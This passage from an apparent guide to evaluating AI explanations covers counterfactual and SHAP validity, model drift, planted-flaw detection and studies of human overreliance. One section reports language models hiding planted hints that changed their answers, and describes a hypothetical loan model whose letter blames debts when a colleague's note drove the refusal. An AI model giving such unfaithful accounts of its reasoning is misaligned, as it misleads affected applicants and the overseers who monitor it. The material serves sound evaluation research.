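Hancox-Li and Kumar suggest these ideas but do not test them on readers, and there is some reason to doubt them. Kaur and colleagues found that participants were often confused by the numbers in the charts but used them anyway. One did not fully understand the SHAP values and assumed that the designers had a good reason for showing them. Another trusted a tool more because its charts were unfamiliar. An unfamiliar display may therefore make some readers more deferential instead of more careful. Marking the specific inputs that the model cannot separate seems safer than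 making the whole chart strange, because it gives readers a reason for the uncertainty.

The bank could add two sentences below the attribution in the loan letter: "The +9 compares you with the average applicant and does not show how your score would change if you paid off debts. With debts of €8,500, we would have approved your application." These sentences explain the attribution's limit and give readers the information they wanted. If the addition raised the share of correct answers to an out-of-scope question from 29% to 50%, as the chatbot's warnings did, about 80 readers for each version of the letter would be enough to detect the increase, according to the formula from the previous section.

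## Finding the conditions under which the natural reading is false

The quiz shows which conclusions readers draw from an explanation, but not whether those conclusions are true. With a different model, our applicant's conclusion from the +9 could be wrong, and she couldn't tell from the letter, which would be the same. The fourth step is therefore to run the model and check each common conclusion. This step addresses the last factor on Hancox-Li and Kumar's list, the contexts that could cause an explanation method to fail.

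### What an applicant assumes about a target

Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She decides to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. The counterfactual establishes only that she would be approved with a balance of exactly $14,000 at her present age and income, but her plan assumes that she would still be approved with that balance when she is two years older and earns $5,000 more.

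**Monotonicity** means that going further in the recommended direction never turns an approval back into a refusal. If it holds for the balance and $14,000 is enough for approval, so is $16,000. It can fail in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can produce isolated pockets of approval and refusal. A single tree does not guarantee it either. In another of the paper's examples, a model predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree, and the counterfactual is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. This holds only if the person's education does not exceed a master's degree, so a doctorate could bring back the unfavourable prediction.

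**Stability of the counterfactual** means that each input has a range around its target value, and the model approves every combination of values within these ranges. The applicant needs the range for age to include 34 and the range for income to include $55,000. If the model is stricter with people over 33, she could save the full $10,000 and the bank would still refuse her.

**Stability around the input** means that the same change works for similar people. The model refuses everyone in some range around the applicant and would approve all of them if they made the change she was told to make. That range might cover people aged 30 to 35 who earn $45,000 to $55,000 and have less than $5,000. Stability fails if a similar person who earns slightly less would need $30,000 instead of $14,000. The applicant's own plan does not depend on stability, but a debt adviser who uses her letter to guide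 other clients relies on it.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no information about how the model treats other cases, even if it is monotonic. A flexible enough model can approve at that one point and give any decisions at any finite number of others. Either kind of stability makes the counterfactual informative, but the ranges may still be too small to be useful, so the provider has to state their size.

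Even with our bank's weighted sum, the applicant could meet a debt target of €8,500 and still be refused. Her score would be 29.75, and the bank refuses applicants at 30, which she would reach if her income then fell by €500. Checking one input at a time can miss such cases. An income €400 lower adds 0.2 to the score, and debts €100 above the target add 0.15. Either change alone leaves her approved, but both together bring her score to 30.1. A target of €8,000 would be safer, because it gives a score of 29 and leaves her approved with an income as low as €30,000.

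### A plot that rises while the patient's risk falls

In Günther and colleagues' second example, a doctor uses SHAP to examine a model that predicts heart disease. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient, and the doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values. This property, called **local stability**, holds when the SHAP value of each input stays within a chosen tolerance of this patient's value across a group of similar patients. It failed for a random forest, where some patients of nearly the same age had positive values for age and others had negative values.

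Local stability also limits how much the prediction can vary, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. If there are ten inputs and each one's SHAP value can differ from this patient's by at most 0.05, the output for anyone in the group is within 0.5 of this patient's.

A doctor can learn more from a dependence plot, which shows many patients' SHAP values for age plotted against their ages. In the example, the values are mostly between −0.3 and −0.1 around age 43 and reach zero at about 53. A doctor might infer that the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, but this doesn't always follow. The researchers found a patient whose predicted risk fell when they raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed, even though the SHAP values of similar patients rose with age.

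An invented model shows how this can happen. Between the ages of 43 and 53, its risk score rises by 10 points for patients without exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exertion) and falls by 5 for patients with it. One patient in five has angina. SHAP averages the effect of age over the two orders in which the inputs can go in:

- If age goes in first, the calculation averages over patients with and without angina, and the change is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7.
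- If angina goes in first, the change for a patient who has it is −5.

The SHAP value for age therefore rises by (7 − 5) / 2 = 1. The SHAP value for angina falls by 6 at the same time, so the score falls by 5. A plot for age shows only the rise of 1.

This cannot happen in an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input. Few complex models are additive everywhere, but a model may be nearly additive within a group of similar patients, a property called **local additivity**. To test for it, the provider measures how much an input's SHAP value varies among patients with the same value of that input. If this variance averages at most ε for each of the d inputs, an additive model can approximate the real model's outputs in the group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

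The more each SHAP value depends on its own input alone, the closer the model is to a sum of separate effects. However, this guarantee weakens with the square of the number of inputs. With 10 inputs and a leftover variance of 0.0001, the limit on the average squared error is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. With 20 inputs, the typical error could be 0.2. The real error may be much smaller, and the provider can measure it directly. Even when the average error is small, the error for one patient can be large.

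### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider run these checks and deliver the results with the explanation, on an explanation card. Their card for a loan applicant, based on German credit data from the time of the Deutsche Mark (DM), has four parts:

- **The counterfactual.** The applicant should open a savings account and increase her savings to 100 DM.
- **Where it holds.** It remains valid as long as she has more than 100 DM in savings and does not open a checking account. Her housing and other credits make no difference.
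- **What could undo it.** Changes in other facts, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her financially, may alter the decision.
- **Who else it applies to.** Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, would get the same decision and the same advice.

This card was easy to build because the model is a single decision tree. The tree sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, and everyone who reaches the same endpoint gets the same decision. The questions leading to the counterfactual's endpoint therefore define its region of stability exactly, and a program can insert them into a text template.

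A random forest or neural network has no such list of conditions, so the provider would have to search for exceptions. Suppose the provider tries 300 random combinations from the proposed region and the model approves them all. If 1% of the region led to refusal, the chance of finding no refusal would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The provider can then be fairly confident that exceptions are rare, but can't rule them out.

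For the SHAP card, the researchers take the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and plot their SHAP values for age. They then vary each patient's age, keep everything else fixed and record how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. The plot roughly shows how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but the doctor should not use it for that purpose if they are far apart.

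A card for our applicant could read: "If you reduce your debts to €8,000 or less, our present model would approve your application, as long as you earn at least €30,000 and stay in your current job. If you change jobs, ask us for a new calculation."

Cards make the provider, rather than the reader, responsible for finding out when the natural reading is false. Without a card, the applicant has to suspect that a larger balance might count against her, and she has no reason to suspect this and no way to check it. The provider can check because it has the model. But it also chooses which conclusions to check and how to word the result, so an outsider should be able to repeat the checks.

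Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the cards prevent misreadings. The chatbot experiment in the previous section makes it plausible that stating limits helps, but its participants could ask questions. Readers of the SHAP card must also interpret a scatter plot with three lines. An evaluator should therefore give readers of the finished card the same quiz as readers of any other explanation.

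### Inputs that carry the same information

Readers of a feature attribution often treat the order of the inputs as a fact about lending or medicine. When inputs are strongly correlated, the order may be due to chance in training. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the bank retrains it 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, income can rank first in about half of the runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

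They also prove that no method can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one relies more on the first input and the other relies more on the second. A method that ranks the two inputs must either rank them differently for each model or be wrong about one of the models. The only other choice is to leave the inputs unranked.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the inputs cannot be separated. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support. But if a bank used only one model to refuse an applicant, the average is the wrong explanation for her, because it may differ from that model's SHAP values. It would be the right explanation if the bank averaged the models' scores to make its decisions.

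They also offer a test of whether one input ranks above another. They divide the average difference between the two inputs' SHAP values by its standard error, and treat the order as unstable if the result is below 1.96. Suppose the average difference is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2 across models. With 25 models the result is 0.4 / (2/√25) = 1, so the order counts as unstable. With 400 models the result is 4, so it counts as stable. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, about 42% of single models reverse the order in both cases. An evaluator who wants to know whether one model's ranking is reliable should count how many models reverse the order.

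Correlation causes other problems that depend on the version of SHAP. With the observational version, an input loses part of its credit to its duplicates, as in the postcode example. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports the same effect in malware detectors. As the researchers added redundant inputs, credit moved away from the inputs the detectors used, although the detectors performed as well as before. Readers are also unlikely to notice when a version of SHAP relies on impossible combinations of inputs, since *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated one such version the clearest.

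### Changing data and updated models

A counterfactual describes the model as it was when the bank calculated the counterfactual. Suppose our applicant takes a year to reduce her debts to €8,500. Her longer credit history and time in the job lower her score further, to 28.25. If the bank has lowered its cut-off from 30 to 28 in the meantime, it will refuse her again, although she made the change described in the letter.

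Models can also change gradually. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, trained models on 1,000 artificial cases and kept updating them as 2,000 more arrived. The relationship between inputs and outcomes shifted slowly throughout. Counterfactuals that were valid at the start quickly became invalid, including those from a method built to withstand model changes. Such methods are usually designed for one limited change, but here the changes accumulated.

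The researchers' remedy adjusts a counterfactual whenever the current model rejects it or is less than 60% confident in it. About 99% of the adjusted counterfactuals were valid at the end. This keeps the explanation accurate by changing the target, which does little for someone who has spent a year working towards the old one. The data were also artificial, so the speed of the decline can't be used to estimate how long a bank's letters would stay valid.

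People who follow the advice can cause the change themselves. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) points out that their actions alter the data the bank uses to train its next model, and that model may no longer approve them.

A good result at launch therefore does not show that explanations will still be valid in later years. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that existing measures assess explanations at a single point in time. A bank can recheck its explanations at little cost by storing the counterfactuals it sends to applicants and running them through every new version of the model. If 30 of last year's 200 no longer lead to approval, 15% of those letters are out of date, and the bank knows which applicants to contact. It should also print an expiry date on each letter.

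### Flaws that nobody thought to look for

Engineers often use explanations to check that a model relies on sensible information. If they see nothing wrong, they may conclude that the model is sound. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes several well-known cases in which this check exposed a flaw. One image model recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another detected pneumonia partly from markers that differed between hospitals. But these cases do not show how many flaws people missed.

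Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured that in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting flaws in models. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category, so that the model learned to use this signal as a shortcut. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

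They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. These are the median ratings of the faulty models:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible flaws | Told about possible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
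| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the faulty models without a warning. The only group that clearly rejected them had received a warning and saw how much named concepts mattered to the model, a method that requires someone to name the suspicious concept in advance. The heatmaps also caused false alarms, because they highlighted the tag even for models that did not use it.

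*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective even when the flaw is unknown. Later results give more support to the sceptics, at least for heatmaps. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained models to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it did not appear at all.

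The models trained on the first version did learn the clue, because they performed much worse when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images whichever version the model had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple filter that detects edges without using the model.

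A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, even when the model does. This finding is about images and may not hold for SHAP values for a loan application. In either case, the better test is to remove the suspected clue and see whether the output changes.

Automated searches help only partly. Delzer and Bender tested a tool that groups heatmaps to reveal different strategies within one model. It struggled when features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Methods that use explanations to repair a known flaw did better, and generally outperformed methods that don't use explanations. Explanations may therefore be more useful for repairing a flaw than for discovering it.

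An evaluator can measure how likely reviewers are to discover a flaw by copying Adebayo and colleagues' design. The bank would plant a flaw in a copy of its model, mix the copy with sound models and ask its reviewers which ones they would approve. If only 2 of 10 reviewers reject the faulty copy, their approval of the real model is weak evidence that the model is sound. The bank should also test the model on data from another branch or period, where an accidental clue is likely to disappear.

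### Whether a language model's stated reason was the real one

When a language model makes a decision and explains it, readers assume that the stated reason produced the decision. Researchers usually test this by planting a reason of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor chose C.
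3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases acknowledge the hint.

The best-known study, from 2025, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young later tested 12 models with publicly available parameters on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an average of 69.7%, and model size made little difference. The models acknowledged a hint based on unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

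These figures are not evidence that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, but his hints were more explicit and the judging was different. Scores depend heavily on the judging method. A second procedure, combining keyword rules with three other language models as judges, put the overall average at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the expert's opinion it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, partly because it counted any mention of the professor, whereas the main judge required the reasoning to depend on the hint.

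It also matters which text the reader sees. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A refused applicant would normally receive only the final answer.

The most recent measurements also vary widely. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) measures how often eleven models give the hinted answer without disclosing the hint, minus how often they would give that answer anyway. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. A bank cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

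Planted hints are a narrow test because real decisions rarely depend on a single inserted sentence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) adds two measures. One changes each concept in a question and checks whether the explanation emphasises the concepts that most affect the answer. The other checks whether the explanation helps a second model predict the original model's answers to related questions. Such measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls their validation an open problem.

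*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that produces random numbers, and stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The names were therefore a cause of the error, regardless of how the model might have explained it.

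Karvonen and colleagues automated these investigations for about one or two dollars per case. They then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could help another model predict the effect of such edits. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, although similar tools had helped to uncover behaviours that researchers had trained into models. They also cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions. Their own test uses behaviours with a clear cause that an edit can reveal, so it provides little evidence about decisions with many small causes.

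A bank can use the same approach. Suppose a language model reads loan files, and one file contains a colleague's note saying "I would turn this one down." The model refuses the application in 28 of 30 runs, and its letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason. The evaluator lowers the debts to the average and gets 27 refusals. She then restores the debts, deletes the note and gets 4. The note was the main cause, and the letter is misleading. If neither edit alone had changed the result, the evaluator should have made both together, because either reason might have been enough for a refusal.

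### Conditions, symptoms and checks

| Condition | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model approves only a small or irregular region around the target | An applicant reaches the target and the bank still refuses | Run combinations of values around and beyond the target |
| Inputs interact | The SHAP plot rises while the person's own prediction falls | Vary the input for this person and for similar people |
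| Inputs are strongly correlated | The top reason changes when the bank retrains the model | Retrain at least 20 times and count the reversals |
| The data, model or cut-off changes | Old counterfactuals no longer lead to approval | Run stored counterfactuals through every new version |
| The model relies on an unknown shortcut | Explanations look normal, but accuracy falls on data from elsewhere | Test on data from another source, and see whether reviewers catch a planted flaw |
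| A language model explains its own decision | Removing the stated reason leaves the decision unchanged | Edit the stated reason and other likely causes, with about 30 runs for each version |

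## Measuring the effect on people who decide with the model's help

People can understand an accurate explanation without making better decisions. The fifth step is therefore to test how people decide when they have the explanation. A bank might give its loan officers explanations to help them notice when the model's recommendations are wrong. But the explanations may only make the recommendations more convincing, so that officers follow them more often whether they are right or wrong. If a study reports only overall accuracy, readers can easily mistake this greater reliance on the model for better judgment.

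### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Suppose the officers at another bank decide 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them. The officers can only approve or refuse each application, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers follow | 85% of 80 = 68 | 95% of 80 = 76 |
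| Wrong recommendations that officers reject | 50% of 20 = 10 | 20% of 20 = 4 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 |
| Cases in which officers agree with the model | 78 | 92 |

Accuracy rises by 2 points, but the officers catch 4 of the model's errors instead of 10. **Overreliance**, or following a model's output when it is wrong, rises from 50% to 80%. **Underreliance**, or rejecting an output that is right, falls from 15% to 5%. The officers are now worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and they are only as accurate as the model alone.

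Whether the explanations help the bank depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. With explanations, the officers follow 8 more correct recommendations but miss 6 more errors. The explanations do more harm than good if missing an error costs more than about 1.3 times as much as rejecting a correct recommendation. Suppose the model recommended approval in all 100 cases, and the bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €5,000 on a default. Without explanations, the officers approve 68 good loans and 10 bad ones, and the bank makes €18,000. With explanations, they approve 76 good loans and 16 bad ones, and the bank loses €4,000.

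The gain also depends on how accurate the model is. If the officers' habits stay the same and the model is right in a share p of cases, explanations change accuracy by

0.10p − 0.30(1 − p) = 0.40p − 0.30

This is zero when p is 0.75. If the economy changes and the model is right only 60% of the time, the same explanations lower accuracy by 6 points.

Explanations that raise average accuracy but make people miss more of the model's errors are unacceptable when the person is there to catch those errors. A bank that promises a human review of every refusal cannot defend explanations that make its reviewers miss 16 errors out of 20, because wrongly refused applicants depend on the reviewers to notice. Such explanations are easier to accept when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and when the model is reliably better than the people using it.

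### Designing the study

The evaluator should randomly assign people to at least three groups: one that gets no aid, one that sees the model's output, and one that sees the output with the explanation. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the explanation. Comparing the third group with the first would mix that effect with the benefit of the model's output. The second group should also see everything else the finished system would show, such as the model's confidence.

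Another group should see a meaningless explanation, for the reason given in the section on calculating an explanation's value. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a control, in which researchers shuffled the contributions in explanations of insulin doses, had experts check that the results did not happen to make medical sense, and did not tell the doctors that these explanations were faulty.

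The test cases must include some in which the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, as the researchers acknowledge. Agreeing with the model more often could only improve their accuracy, so the study could not detect overreliance.

Splitting the results by whether the model was right can also reveal an effect when a study is too small to detect a change in overall accuracy. In the invented example, detecting the rise in accuracy from 78% to 80% would take about 6,500 independent decisions per group, according to the formula used earlier. Detecting the fall in the share of errors caught, from 50% to 20%, would take only about 36 wrong recommendations per group, or about 180 cases at the model's usual error rate. Both numbers increase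 if each officer makes many decisions.

The evaluator could save time by including extra cases that the model gets wrong, but officers who often see the model fail may become more suspicious of it than they would be at work.

Many studies ask people to decide alone first, then show them the model's output and let them change their answer. Researchers can then distinguish people who changed their minds because of the model from people who would have agreed with it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people follow the right outputs and reject the wrong ones, and 20 of them used this sequence. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) counts two kinds of change: positive consultations, where someone replaces a wrong answer with the model's right one, and negative consultations, where someone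 gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

But deciding first can change how people use the model. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people agreed with the model less often when they had to commit to a decision first. If the bank's officers see the score as soon as they open a file, the main test should also show it then.

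Trust ratings cannot replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone can trust a system highly without checking its advice, or rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice. Twenty of the 22 studies also used participants without relevant expertise and so provide little evidence about professionals.

The evaluator should also record how long people look at the explanation. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, with help from a model that was right in 11 of 15 cases. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the model's advice before giving their final answer. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, and 87% of those who received it didn't follow it. That case was easy and the model agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Participants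 still improved from 65.5% to 72.3% correct after seeing the model's advice. A study can therefore find that people do better with explanations even if few read them closely.

### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The meta-analyses described here use a standardised effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation among individuals. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 means a difference of 2 points.

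*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers covering newer studies of generative AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) looked specifically at explanations, in 27 articles, and included only tasks in which people choose between fixed options.

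| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI v people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| | People with AI v the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI v people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| | People with AI v the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
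| Haag, 2026 | Output and explanation v no aid | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| | Output and explanation v output only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

People do better with AI's help than without it, but on average the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). Showing people an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference.

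Haag's two comparisons show that little of the benefit comes from the explanation. The comparison with people who saw only the model's output covers 7,706 participants, and its average effect of 0.09 would be a gain of about 1 percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points. Even this may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies that Haag rated as having a higher risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

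The kind of explanation did not significantly change the result. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02.

The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is more favourable. It found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but those gains include the benefit of the AI itself. The systems that gave explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

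None of these averages shows whether people caught more of the model's mistakes. In the invented example, the officers missed more of them, yet with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2-point gain would be an effect size of 0.2, about twice Haag's average. Only individual experiments can show what happens to errors.

### Experiments in which explanations mostly increased agreement

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, described earlier, explanations barely changed participants' accuracy on the beer and book reviews, although the study gave the explanations a good chance to help. The model was about as accurate as the participants, who earned a bonus for beating it and learned after each answer whether they had been right. A third task used logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), with explanations adapted from an exam preparation book.

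In all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and confidence did better than the model alone or people alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, against 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. Adding an explanation of the model's answer did not significantly improve accuracy on the beer reviews or the LSAT questions. In both tasks, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

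The researchers also tried to prevent this by adapting the explanation to the model's confidence. People saw only the reasons for the model's answer when confidence was high, and also saw reasons for the second most likely answer when it was low. They then agreed with the model less often when it was unsure, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. An officer who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right decision.

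Professionals can have the same difficulty. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a systematically biased model. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

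Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. An ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, somewhat more than the model alone did. Healthcare Dive reports that a biased model made clinicians less accurate and that explanations did not significantly help. Explanations may still have a small benefit, but a hospital cannot count on them to protect patients from a biased model. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

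Specialists reading images may gain little from explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not significant.

Matschak and colleagues offer a possible reason for these mixed results. They asked 200 people to classify prices with a model's help, and gave some of them explanations of its advice. People who found the system more transparent abandoned fewer right answers to follow wrong advice. But they also thought the system was more competent and carried more of the responsibility, and people who held either belief more strongly accepted more wrong advice. An explanation could therefore have opposite effects on the same person.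 The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured the beliefs, so they cannot prove that the beliefs caused the mistakes.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results for professionals. In the first of two experiments, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, and about half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to the score. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

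| | Workers: score only | Workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Of these workers, 73.1% did better than the model, whose balanced accuracy was 95.6%. The workers took about five seconds per image with heatmaps, no longer than without them.

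The radiologists' accuracy also rose, but only because they followed the model's correct outputs more often. As in the invented example, they overruled fewer of its wrong ones. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps mainly reduced false alarms.

Both experiments provide little evidence about wrong outputs. The model's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each, so the rates in the last row could be quite different if it had been wrong about five others. About 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than these professionals would normally see.

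Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking an output is worth the effort. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Its explanation highlighted a path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

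In the small and medium mazes, people followed wrong suggestions about as often with the explanation as without it. In the largest maze, the explanation reduced overreliance, apparently because checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Further experiments supported this account. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more than ones that listed the route in words, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for a correct answer.

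Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of five, and checking a case always reveals any error. If a check takes ten minutes, an officer spends an average of 50 minutes for each error found. An explanation that shortens the check to three minutes reduces this to 15 minutes. But if the model is wrong in only one case out of 50, even a three-minute check takes 150 minutes per error, and officers may reasonably stop checking. A more accurate model can therefore lead to more overreliance in the cases it still gets wrong.

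### What separates successes from failures

The successful explanations gave people something they could check quickly against evidence they already had. A maze path that crosses a wall must be wrong. A factory worker can compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with a picture of a faultless board. The comparison took little special knowledge, since people recruited online also improved by 6.3 points with the heatmaps. A heatmap on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion. This may be why the heatmaps did not help radiologists catch more of the model's errors, although Senoner and colleagues did not test this.

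An explanation's faithfulness to the model isn't enough for such a check. An attribution may correctly show our loan officer that debts added 9 points to the applicant's score, but the officer can't use this to prove the recommendation right or wrong, because nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay. However, the officer can compare the recorded debt of €14,000 with the applicant's bank statement. The same explanation might therefore help officers catch mistakes in the data but not mistakes in the prediction, so the evaluator should test the two separately.

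It also helps if people can recognise the model's errors without an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, book reviews were the exception to the general pattern. When the model was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly by themselves. The researchers suggest that participants saw the model make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

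Learning of this kind requires feedback, which most experiments do not provide. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 told any participants whether their answers were right. The researchers again compared people working with AI to the better of the two alone:

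| | Effect (g) | 95% interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

The difference between studies with and without feedback is large, and the direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other features of the studies. But the effect with feedback could still be zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback in an experiment, so the studies with feedback may also have used easier tasks or better-matched models.

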